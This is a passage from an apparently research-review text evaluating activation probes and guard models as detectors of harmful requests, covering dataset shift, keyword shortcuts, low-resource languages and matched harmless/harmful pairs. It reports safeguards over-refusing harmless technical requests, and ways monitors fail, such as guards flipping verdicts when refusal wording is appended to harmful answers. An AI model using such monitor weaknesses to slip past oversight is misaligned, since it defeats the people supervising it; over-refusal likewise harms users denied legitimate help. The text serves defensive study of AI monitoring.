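Most of the test set behind the headline figures comes from the datasets used to fit the detector. Of the 670 harmful requests, 370 are further AdvBench requests, and of the 750 harmless ones, 500 are further Alpaca instructions. The rest come from datasets not used in fitting. The AUROCs for each combination of datasets show the effect of a new dataset more directly.

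| Harmful requests | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (used in fitting) | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

Scores fall by about three points against Alpaca and about two against XSTest when the harmful dataset is new. The lowest score for any single model is 0.941. These results are good evidence that the direction generalises from one collection of openly harmful requests to another.

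The probe separated harmful requests from XSTest's 250 harmless prompts more easily than from Alpaca's ordinary instructions, even though XSTest was meant to be the hard control and its prompts resemble harmful ones on the surface. Schwarz's probes flagged almost none of the XSTest prompts but most of the harmless requests in matched pairs. A low false-positive rate on XSTest is therefore poor evidence that a probe will not flag harmless requests on dangerous topics.

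The 1% false-positive rate also depends on only seven or eight of the 750 prompts. On the four instruction-tuned models, recall rose from 81% to 91% when Llorente-Saguer put the request in the model's chat template and took activations from only the last token. All the prompts were single requests in clean English.

The study also tests one change to the model itself, which matters when a developer trains a model further and keeps the old probe. For three of the four model families, a direction fitted on the base model lost at most one point of AUROC on the instruction-tuned version. For Gemma-3, AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.922, and recall at 1% false positives fell from 75% to 18%. Fitting a new direction restored the performance.

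### Guard models on the same tests

Both studies ran published guard models on their test sets. In Llorente-Saguer's test, WildGuard caught 99.6% of the harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate and Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2%, both more than the probe. ShieldGemma, which has 9 billion parameters, caught 30.4% despite an AUROC of 0.939. In Fomin's test, Llama Guard 3 flagged 97% of the plain harmful requests and 3% of the harmless examples. The probe caught 64% at the same false-positive rate.

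On other attacks, however, the probe did better. At that rate, it caught 56% of jailbreaks and 60% of indirect injections, compared with 29% and 27% for Llama Guard 3. Of two text classifiers built to detect prompt injection, one missed every plain harmful request, and the other caught nearly all of them but flagged 82% of the harmless examples.

These comparisons favour guards on the requests they were built for, but they do not test guards and probes equally strictly. Leave-one-dataset-out testing keeps the test dataset out of the probe's training data. The researchers could not withhold a dataset from the guards, which had already been trained on their makers' own data.

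### Synthetic training data and real conversations

McKenzie and colleagues tested a probe on data that differed from its training data in more ways. They trained it to detect high-stakes conversations using about 8,000 messages written by GPT-4o, then tested it on six outside datasets covering harmful requests, tool use, medical records, doctor–patient conversations, posts about mental health and multilingual attacks. Each dataset contains equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples, so the probe could not infer the label from the source.

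The probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an average AUROC of 0.916 across the six datasets. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best prompted language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They would use the probe as the first stage of a cascade, where a false-positive rate of 20–40% may be acceptable.

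Only two of the six datasets were wholly new, because the researchers had used parts of the other four to choose between designs. On one of the two, the multilingual attacks, the probe did better than every text-based detector except the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. It did worse than nearly all of them on the other, the mental-health posts, and the researchers could not explain why.

GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, and the researchers discarded conversations it rated as ambiguous. Discarding these conversations makes the test easier than live traffic, which includes them. In a summary of the project, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels 86.7% of the time and with each other 77.6% of the time.

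The probe did far better than a classifier based on word frequencies on the same datasets, so it does more than count words. Single words could still cause errors. Besides the false alarm over "emergency" exit doors, the probe missed prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering". In another miss, "jammer" had a high score, but most of the attention weight fell on "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the message as low-stakes.

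McKenzie and colleagues varied one property of their synthetic data at a time. They trained on one language, length, tone or style and tested on the others, and accuracy hardly changed. The languages were English, French, German and Hindi, and the lengths ran from about 20 to about 200 words. GPT-4o wrote all the messages by the same procedure, which isolates the effects of length and language, but the test covers a narrow range of both. The result may not hold for much longer texts or multi-turn attacks, and the Gemini probe did much worse on multi-turn attacks than on short ones.

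A small amount of labelled data from the new setting closes much of the performance gap. McKenzie and colleagues report that 32 examples raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97. The activations therefore contained usable information about the new datasets that the probe trained on synthetic messages had not used.

### Low-resource languages

Models refuse harmful requests less often in languages that are scarce in their training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, such as English and Chinese, and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, such as Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. The paper also examined whether the models' activations still separate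 harmful from harmless requests when the models fail to refuse.

They used the difference-of-means method to compute a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages, then used it to score requests in the other 13. AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them, including several in which the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful requests. A probe can therefore detect harmful requests that the model would answer.

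However, harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so a threshold set on high-resource languages would miss more harmful requests in low-resource ones. This is largely threshold shift. With only one or two labelled examples per class from the new language, Aziz and colleagues could often choose a threshold with a clearly better F1.

The correction has limits. On two further multilingual benchmarks, the best detector for Gemma-2-9B had a balanced accuracy (the mean of recall and the share of harmless requests let through) of 0.933 and 0.902. For Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier that used ten directions instead of one scored 0.765 and 0.713. Even at 0.933, the miss rate and the false-positive rate average nearly 7%, far more than a service that receives few harmful requests could accept.

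### Why similar numbers lead to different conclusions

Fomin tested probes on Llama models on unseen datasets and got an AUROC of 0.912, while McKenzie and colleagues got 0.916. Fomin calls this a failure to generalise, because the AUROC in cross-validation was 0.996. McKenzie and colleagues call their result robust, because their probes matched medium-sized language models using a tiny fraction of the compute. Both descriptions are reasonable given the comparisons behind them, but we can't tell from either AUROC whether the detector is good enough to use.

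A rough conversion makes the practical difference clearer. If harmful and harmless scores follow normal curves of equal width, AUROC determines recall at a 1% false-positive rate:

$$\text{recall} = \Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}) - 2.33\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| AUROC | Recall by the formula | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.996 (Fomin, cross-validation) | 92% | |
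| 0.982 (Llorente-Saguer) | 74% | 80% |
| 0.916 (McKenzie and colleagues) | 35% | 43% |
| 0.912 (Fomin, unseen datasets) | 34% | |
| 0.85 (Aziz and colleagues, exceeded in most languages) | 19% | |

Real scores don't follow the formula exactly, and the measured values are averages over models or datasets. Still, even a fall in AUROC from 0.98 to 0.91 cuts recall at this false-positive rate roughly in half.

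Llorente-Saguer reports an AUROC of at least 0.96 on HarmBench and Fomin a recall of 43%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, whereas Fomin measured recall at a cut-off of 0.5 chosen without any HarmBench data. Llorente-Saguer used 200 standard HarmBench requests, while Fomin used 400, including some with additional context. Fomin's probe also had to learn one boundary for jailbreaks, injections, password extraction and harmful requests together, while Llorente-Saguer's had to learn only openly harmful requests. The two studies do not show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

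The choice of harmless examples matters at least as much. Llorente-Saguer's harmful and harmless requests come from different datasets, so differences between sources can still help the probe. In McKenzie and colleagues' test sets, both classes come from the same source, which removes that help. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) measured the same change to a probe's input on a Qwen model in two ways. The gain was 2.4 AUROC points against harmless prompts from the same datasets as the attacks and 0.8 points against one shared harmless pool, partly because only four of the nine attack datasets had harmless prompts of their own.

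The optimistic results therefore support only the claim that a probe trained on openly harmful requests can rank other openly harmful requests above ordinary instructions. Performance drops more when the type of attack, the source of the harmless text or the form of the conversation also changes.

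## Whether probes detect harm or surface wording

Probes do worse on unfamiliar datasets, possibly because they never learned to detect harm. Wang and colleagues argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes instead learn trigger words, such as "kill", and instructional patterns, meaning the phrasing and format typical of harmful datasets.

Their argument bears on three claims that need different evidence:

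- The activations encode harm. They contain information that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones even when topic and wording are alike.
- A probe can learn to read that information, given suitable training data.
- A particular probe did learn to read it from the data its developer used.

A probe that detects harm shows that the model's activations encode harm. But wording alone may be enough to label every training example correctly, and a probe that relies on wording shows much less.

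### The argument of *False Sense of Security*

When Wang and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same pair of datasets, accuracy was consistently above 98%. They then trained probes on Alpaca's harmless instructions and one harmful dataset, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three datasets not used in training. On seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, the probes detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench. The table gives the results for three of the models.

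| Probed model | Harmful training set | Dolly flagged (harmless) | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
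| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

A probe that had learned a stable notion of harmfulness, they reason, would not fail so badly on other openly harmful requests.

A naive Bayes classifier is far simpler than a probe and does nearly as well on familiar data. It uses no language model. It counts how often each word, or each run of two or three words, appears in the harmful and the harmless training examples, and combines those frequencies to classify a request. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% for most pairs of datasets.

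The third premise comes from an experiment in which GPT-4o replaced the dangerous parts of harmful requests with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests classified only 8–37% of these rewrites as harmless and flagged the rest. When GPT-4o rephrased the rewrites without changing their meaning, the probes classified 83–100% of them as harmless. The table shows the results for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless class.

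| Probed model | Harmful dataset | Accuracy on original data | Harmless rewrites passed | Rephrased rewrites passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

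The probes flagged 40–80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which suggests that they respond to trigger words. However, Schwarz measured rates near zero on the same prompts.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether their choice of probe caused these errors. Their standard probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from both classes. Logistic regression and a small neural network made similar errors on the harmless rewrites of AdvBench, passing only about 23–30% of them as harmless. Probes trained on activations from the first, middle and last layers all had high accuracy on familiar data but recall below 50% on AdvBench. Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, gave similar results to the tuned versions. They conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing.

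### Low recall and the position of the boundary

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them is recall at the threshold the classifier learned in training. The paper reports neither AUROC nor recall at a recalibrated threshold, so the low figures could be due to threshold shift.

The Dolly results allow a partial check. Suppose a probe flags a share $f$ of the harmless requests and a share $r$ of the harmful ones. Every harmless request it flags has a higher score than every harmful request it misses, so at least $f(1-r)$ of all harmful–harmless pairs are in the wrong order:

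$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - f(1-r)$$

For Gemma-3-27B trained with BeaverTailsEval and tested on HarmBench, the upper limit is $1 - 0.208 \times 0.835 = 0.83$. Across all 28 combinations of model, training set and harmful test set, it ranges from 0.83 to 0.95, so a new threshold could not have restored near-perfect separation. The true values may be much lower. In 14 of the 28 combinations, the probe flagged a smaller share of the harmful requests than of Dolly's harmless instructions, so at its original threshold it did worse than random flagging.

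Low recall at a fixed threshold can also understate how well a probe ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. Schwarz trained several alternative classifiers on AdvBench and Alpaca. At their original thresholds, they caught only 20–67% of the harmful requests in matched pairs, but the logistic-regression probes among them had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.89.

Sentence form may explain part of the drop in performance. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that partly learned to treat questions as harmful would do very well in training and then miss AdvBench's harmful instructions. The probes can't be relying on question form alone, because Dolly also contains many questions and they classified most of it as harmless. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, but it is consistent with Llorente-Saguer's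 finding that a direction fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca, both mostly instructions, ranked HarmBench well.

The poor transfer is good evidence that these probes did not learn to detect harm. It does not show whether the activations encode harm, or whether a probe trained on different data could detect it.

### Word counts with nearly the same score

Two classifiers can get the same score in different ways, especially on an easy test. If a fifth of a dataset of 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests is held back for testing, the test set contains 200 requests. A probe with 99% accuracy makes two errors on it and a word counter with 96% accuracy makes eight. These are too few errors to compare how the two classifiers work. Because the word counter can pass this test without detecting harm, a probe's high score on it is no evidence that the probe detects harm.

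The first-layer results support the view that the probes detect surface wording. Probes at that layer were already 94–98% accurate on familiar data, even though the model has barely begun to combine the words of a request at that point.

A harder test can separate the two methods. Schwarz trained two text classifiers on the same AdvBench and Alpaca requests as the activation probes. One counted single words and pairs of words, and the other counted runs of three to five characters. Both gave less weight to words or runs that appear in many requests. All the detectors first ranked other AdvBench requests against XSTest's harmless prompts, then ranked the requests in 70 matched pairs.

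| Detector | AUROC, AdvBench against XSTest | AUROC, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.976 | 0.535 |
| Character counts | 0.987 | 0.567 |
| Activation probes on five models | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |

On matched pairs, the word counter did little better than chance, while the probes kept a good part of their ranking ability, so the probes must have used information that the word counts lacked. That information may not be harmfulness, because words with related meanings tend to have similar activations. A probe, unlike a word counter, can therefore respond to an alarming word that never appeared in its training data.

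*False Sense of Security* reports naive Bayes scores only for familiar data. The equivalent comparison would also test it on the unfamiliar datasets. If naive Bayes had caught 0–43% of the harmful requests there, as the probes did, and missed the same ones, the case for a shared mechanism would be much stronger.

Baselines that don't use the language model are also useful for other detectors. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found that a classifier using only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard evaluation.

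Another control measures how easily a probe can memorise words. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) applies it to probes that identify nouns, prepositions and other word classes. The researchers gave each word a random class and trained the probe again. A probe that only recognised individual words would learn the random labels as well as the real ones, so the difference between the two scores indicates how much the probe has learned about the classes themselves. For harmful requests, a researcher could assign a random label to each of a set of alarming words and give that label to every request containing the word.

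### Harmless requests in the phrasing of a harmful dataset

The experiment with harmless rewrites is the strongest part of the argument because it changes the content of the requests but keeps their phrasing. The probes flagged 63–92% of these rewrites, which were meant to be harmless. But in training, requests phrased this way had always been labelled harmful.

A toy example shows that such a probe can fail even when the activations encode harm perfectly. Suppose each request has two activations. The first is 1 for harmful content and 0 for harmless content. The second is 2 for phrasing typical of the harmful dataset and 0 for any other phrasing. The usual training data then consist of harmful requests at (1, 2) and ordinary instructions at (0, 0). A support vector machine places its boundary midway between them and gives the score

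$$s = 0.4x_1 + 0.8x_2 - 1$$

A positive score means "harmful". If the developer adds harmless requests with the same phrasing, at (0, 2), the boundary changes and the score becomes $s = 2x_1 - 1$.

| Request | Activations | Score, usual training | Score, with the added examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, typical phrasing | (1, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless, ordinary phrasing | (0, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Harmless, typical phrasing | (0, 2) | 0.6 | −1 |
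| Harmful, other phrasing | (1, 0) | −0.6 | 1 |

With the usual training, the probe flags the harmless rewrite and misses the harmful request with unfamiliar phrasing, the same two kinds of error that Wang and colleagues observed. The added examples correct both errors without changing the activations. This case shows that the rewrite experiment can't rule out a clean signal for harm, but it doesn't prove that real activations, which are far messier, contain one.

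Some evidence suggests that phrasing strongly affects AdvBench activations. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) found that AdvBench prompts have almost identical activations at the last token. The paper's simplest explanation is that the prompts share a narrow sentence template.

Wang and colleagues rephrased only the harmless rewrites, and the probes then passed most of them. The probes could be detecting harmful content, or they could be passing anything with unfamiliar phrasing. Rephrasing the original harmful requests in the same way would distinguish the two, but the paper does not report this control. If recall stayed high, the probes would have to be using more than phrasing. Their misses on HarmBench and AdvBench suggest that recall would fall.

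The rewriting procedure adds some uncertainty. GPT-4o's instructions were to choose harmless words that sound or look like the dangerous ones, with "launder money" becoming "lauder clothes" as an example. Such nonsense may produce unusual activations for reasons unrelated to harm. GPT-4o was also supposed to keep the original meaning, which conflicts with making a dangerous request harmless. The paper describes no check by human readers, so some of the flagged rewrites may still have been harmful, though a few such failures could not account for error rates of 63–92%.

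Changing only the training data tests more directly whether the contrast is at fault. Kale and Vishwanath did this for prompt injection on six open models. Standard probes flagged 41–80% of conversations that contained no injection and 92–98% of harmless texts formatted like an injection. After the researchers added matched harmless examples to the training data, these rates fell to 4–27% and 3–16% in applications the probes had seen during training. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but detection varied with the model and with how they set the threshold.

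*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports a similar case for probes meant to detect whether a language model is being tested. The usual training data contrast test questions in benchmark format with real requests in a casual style. Probes reached nearly 100% accuracy on this contrast by using the format, which the researchers exposed by evaluating them on data in other formats. They then trained probes on tests and real requests, each in both formats, so that format no longer predicted the label. A probe could still learn to tell tests from real use. However, the researchers measured this on a random fifth of the same data, so it is weaker evidence about how the probe would perform on new formats.

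These results are evidence against the conclusion that probes inherently rely on surface wording. *False Sense of Security* varied the model, the layer and the classifier in its checks, but always took the harmless class from the same kind of source. Training on matched pairs does not by itself settle whether a probe detects harm or wording, since classifiers trained on word counts from Schwarz's matched pairs did nearly as well as those trained on activations.

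### Removing the predictive words

*The Illusion of Intent* calls linear probes "sophisticated keyword counters". Its probes for malicious intent started with an AUROC of 1.0, but after the researchers removed the words that best predicted the label, AUROC fell below 0.10 across several language models.

An AUROC below 0.10 means that a harmless request outscores a harmful one in more than 90% of pairs, so reversing the sign of every score would raise the AUROC above 0.90. Something in the shortened requests still separated the two classes well, but the probe responded to it in the wrong direction. Uninformative scores would instead give an AUROC of 0.5. A pure keyword counter would produce this result if no keywords were left, because it would give every request the same score.

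Such a reversal can happen when the probe gives negative weight to words that also appear in harmful requests. Suppose it adds 6 for "malware" and subtracts 2 for "server", because many harmless training requests also mention servers. A harmful request with both words scores 4, and a harmless request with neither scores 0. Deleting "malware" lowers the harmful request's score to −2, below the harmless one. The deletion could also affect scores by changing the form of the requests. If harmful requests lose more words than harmless ones, they become shorter and less grammatical, and the probe may give low scores to all such fragments.

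Deleting words can also remove the harm the probe is supposed to detect. Without "bomb", the request "How do I build a bomb?" is no longer harmful, and a perfect detector should not flag it. A fall in AUROC is therefore evidence that the probe relies on keywords only if the shortened requests are still recognisably harmful. Researchers can check this by asking people to label the shortened requests, or by replacing alarming words with descriptions that keep the meaning. They can also delete an equal number of other words to measure how much deletion alone lowers AUROC.

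The paper's other test avoids this difficulty by using harmful and harmless prompts that share their vocabulary and differ only in intent. Standard probes showed further weaknesses on these prompts. In a preliminary pilot, training on such pairs improved the results substantially, which is early evidence that probes can learn more than the standard ones had.

Removing text caused smaller losses in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, which tested probes for sandbagging (deliberately poor performance), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. It filtered out text that gave the behaviour away, such as the system prompt or the model's written reasoning, and AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points. Any detector should do worse with less evidence. The size of the loss indicates how much the probe depended on the removed text, but does not establish that the probe had misread it.

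### Evidence that activations encode harm

Wang and colleagues themselves report evidence that language models can recognise harm. When they asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was malicious, the models correctly classified 96.5–99.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench and at least 99.8% of the harmless instructions in Alpaca and Dolly. A model computes its answer from its activations, so information about whether the prompt is harmful must be present somewhere in them while it answers.

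The inference has two gaps. Asking a model the question changes its activations, so its answer may not be represented at the last token of an ordinary request, where the probe is applied. The models, like the probes, could also have relied on topic or wording. The harmless rewrites would have been a better test, but the paper reports the models' answers only for the original datasets.

They also plotted the activations in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the greatest variation. The harmful requests and their harmless rewrites appeared together. This indicates that phrasing or another shared property accounts for much of the variation. Harmfulness could still lie along a direction with less variation, which a suitably trained probe could use even though the plot wouldn't show it.

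Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, provide more direct evidence from Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 chat models. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the end of the chat template that follows it. The informative cases were those in which a model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last token of the instruction, the accepted harmful requests were on average closer to other harmful requests. The refused harmless prompts were closer to other harmless ones, even though the refused prompts came from XSTest and contained alarming words. At the end of the template, activations grouped by whether the model refused or accepted.

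They then computed a difference-of-means direction for harmfulness and added it to the activations of harmless requests, such as "how to kill the lights in my room?" With this direction added, the models tended to answer yes when asked whether the prompt could cause harm. Adding a separate refusal direction tended to leave the answer at no. The harmfulness direction therefore influences the models' judgement of harm, not only whether they refuse.

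This is good evidence that activations encode something close to harm. The direction may also represent other things, because it came from the usual contrast between openly harmful datasets and Alpaca. A direction that partly represented crime as a topic might also lead the model to answer yes. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the representation and report that it performs about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 on several kinds of jailbreak, which supports the claim that a simple classifier can use the representation.

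Ciphers can test whether a probe relies on the spelling of alarming words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) used models further trained on character-level ciphers. Probes trained on the original models still worked on the modified ones, with an AUROC of up to 98.85%. These probes can't have relied on the spelling of particular words, but they may still have relied on vocabulary, since a model that decodes a cipher probably forms activations for the decoded word. The same paper finds that such probes score harmless requests too highly when they contain sensitive biological terms. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, found AUROCs near 0.5 for their attention-based score on encoded text.

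Schwarz tested a smaller change to the text, inserting spaces or underscores into matched requests. The AUROC of a probe on Qwen2.5-32B fell from 0.82 to 0.73 and 0.72. When shown both requests in a pair, the model itself still identified the harmful one about 98% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the model, which read the whole text. The probe received only the first 64 tokens, and the insertions made every request longer than that.

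### Shortcuts in guard models

Text classifiers learn from the same kinds of data as probes and can make similar mistakes. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied guard models that judge a language model's answers. In WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful". In the training set for another guard, GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". A guard trained on either dataset could learn to judge an answer safe because it is worded like a refusal.

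To test whether a guard mistakes refusal wording for harmlessness, researchers added a sentence of refusal to answers that were otherwise still harmful. They measured the share of harmful answers for which at least one of three such sentences changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. They also tried three control sentences, including an unrelated fact, to measure the effect of adding any text.

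| Guard | Verdict changed by refusal language | Verdict changed by control sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner, 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The two Nemotron guards were trained on Aegis2 or on data derived from it. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe answers that refuse outright, explain a danger, offer other help or change the subject. Refusal language affected these guards barely more than the control sentences did. The guards also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the training data made the difference, but it is consistent with the audit.

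Some text classifiers also react to single words. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) reports that safeguard models do much worse when the distribution of keywords changes. Li et al. (2026) tested models trained to resist prompt injection and found that inserting one word common in attack data raised false refusals by up to 50%. The matched examples that helped Kale and Vishwanath's probes also improved a text-only filter.

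The three claims about activations also apply to these guard models, because each computes its verdict from its own activations. Feng and colleagues took seven guards and, without retraining them, switched off a small set of internal components associated with the refusal shortcut (0.7% to 8.6% of those they considered). The average share of harmful answers whose verdict changed fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards caught slightly more of the unmodified harmful answers than before. The guards therefore still had the information needed to recognise most of these answers as harmful, but the shortcut had been overriding it.

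## Harmless technical requests on dangerous topics

A detector that responds to the wording or topic of harmful requests will also flag harmless requests with the same wording or topic. People who work in security, medicine or chemistry write such requests every day. A request may be harmless because of the sense of a single word, the action the user asks for, or a fact that the text doesn't mention.

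| Case | Example | What decides whether it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| An alarming word in an innocent sense | "How do I kill a Python process?" | The meaning of the word in its sentence |
| A harmless question on a dangerous topic | "How does ransomware usually spread through an office network?" | The action the user asks for |
| Professional work that needs permission | "List the unpatched servers in this address range and how an intruder would get in" | Who is asking, and who owns the servers |

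A careful reader can tell from the text that the first two requests are harmless. An intruder and a contractor hired by the owner could both write the third in exactly the same words.

### Harmless prompts that look alarming

XSTest and OR-Bench test for over-refusal, the tendency to block or refuse harmless requests because they look harmful. XSTest's harmless prompts include questions like the one about Python. OR-Bench is a larger collection of harmless prompts that language models often refuse.

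Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested several safeguards, one at a time, on Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model. They used 400 prompts from OR-Bench and the 100 harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, each a counterpart to one of its harmful requests. They counted a harmless prompt as refused if a detector blocked it or the model declined to answer.

| Safeguard | Harmful requests blocked | JailbreakBench harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
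|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8% | 16% |
| Guard model, 8 billion parameters | 98% | 26% | 35% |
| Probe, middle layer | 89% | 26% | 25% |
| Probe, early layer | 21% | 15% | 17% |

Compared with the unprotected model, the guard model and the middle-layer probe each raised the refusal rate on harmless JailbreakBench prompts by 18 percentage points, but the guard blocked more harmful prompts. On OR-Bench, the guard raised the refusal rate by 19 points and the probe by 9. The 95% confidence interval around the 26% figure is wide, from 18% to 35%, because there were only 100 JailbreakBench prompts.

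Alotaibi and Ahmed set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of a separate collection of general instructions. At that threshold, the probe flagged 26% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts and 15% of the OR-Bench prompts.

Stacking safeguards so that any of them can block a request led to even more refusals of harmless requests. Together, the study's seven safeguards, some of which alter the instructions or the prompt, refused 83% of the JailbreakBench prompts and 99.5% of the OR-Bench prompts. Of the 83 refused JailbreakBench prompts, 23 had been answered under each safeguard alone.

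These rates include the chat model's own refusals, which vary widely. With no safeguard, Llama-2-7b-chat refused 50% of the JailbreakBench prompts and 88% of the OR-Bench prompts. A developer who measures only the whole system cannot tell how many of its refusals come from the detector.

Guard models also flag harmless requests that were not selected for looking dangerous. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on English and Chinese prompts, taking the harmless ones from real WildChat conversations. PolyGuard-8B, which had the highest F1 on prompts, flagged 9.1% of the harmless prompts and missed 9.6% of the harmful ones. The ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 had much higher false-positive rates than miss rates. The reverse was true of WildGuard, Llama Guard 4, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard. Even so, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a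 harmless exchange about investment products as unqualified financial advice. Three language models assigned the labels by majority vote, so some apparent false positives may be labelling errors.

The main comparison in *TRACE* uses F1, which leaves out the harmless requests a guard correctly lets through:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

PolyGuard's precision, recall and false-positive rate imply that about 53% of the scored prompts were harmful. A guard that flagged every prompt would then have an F1 of about 70%, and five of the 18 guards scored lower.

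*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-Guard, a guard designed for ambiguous requests. It learns from a larger reasoning process to compare a harmless reading of a prompt with a harmful one in its internal states, without writing out the reasoning. Its F1 was 88.0% on the Aegis2.0 dataset. If half of the test prompts were harmful, that score would be compatible with any false-positive rate from 0% to 27%. Here too, F1 alone cannot show whether the method keeps harmless technical questions from being flagged.

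### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

A harmless question about ransomware is a harder test when the detector must also catch a harmful request about ransomware. Schwarz built 450 pairs of requests to test this. Language models drafted each pair with the same topic and a similar form but different requested actions, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair by hand.

A request counted as harmful if carrying it out would materially enable, facilitate or cause harm. Dangerous vocabulary was not enough, and analysing, translating or moderating harmful material counted as harmless. Schwarz withholds the pairs because some contain sensitive instructions, but an invented one shows the idea:

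- "Rewrite this phishing email so that more bank customers click the link."
- "Mark the phrases in this phishing email that should make bank customers suspicious."

The pairs form four separate sets of 70, 120, 217 and 43. The set of 70 is the main test, with seven pairs in each of ten categories. Schwarz first reviewed the candidate pairs for this set without knowing which request in each pair was meant to be harmful or how any probe had scored them.

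The main probes use the difference-of-means method with Llorente-Saguer's pooling and were fitted on 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca instructions. Their AUROC was 0.996–0.999 when tested on other AdvBench requests against XSTest, but fell to 0.701–0.860 on the 70 pairs.

Schwarz also fitted three other classifiers to the same activations: logistic regression, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and a small neural network. Every probe kept the threshold set for about 95% recall on AdvBench. The table shows how many of the 70 harmful and 70 harmless requests each probe flagged.

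| Probed model | Difference of means: harmful | Difference of means: harmless | Logistic regression: harmful | Logistic regression: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 | 69 | 37 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 69 | 69 | 44 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66 | 57 | 35 | 1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 70 | 68 | 47 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66 | 48 | 30 | 2 |

The difference-of-means probes flagged 94–100% of the harmful requests, but also flagged 69–99% of the harmless requests paired with them. Results were similar for the three other sets, with 84–100% of harmful requests and 47–100% of their harmless partners flagged.

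The other classifiers mostly made the opposite error, missing harmful requests. Across all three types and five models, they caught only 20–67% of the harmful requests and flagged 0–21% of the harmless partners. The difference is partly due to where the thresholds were set. Nearly all the paired requests, harmful and harmless, scored above the difference-of-means probes' threshold, while many of the harmful ones scored below the other classifiers' thresholds.

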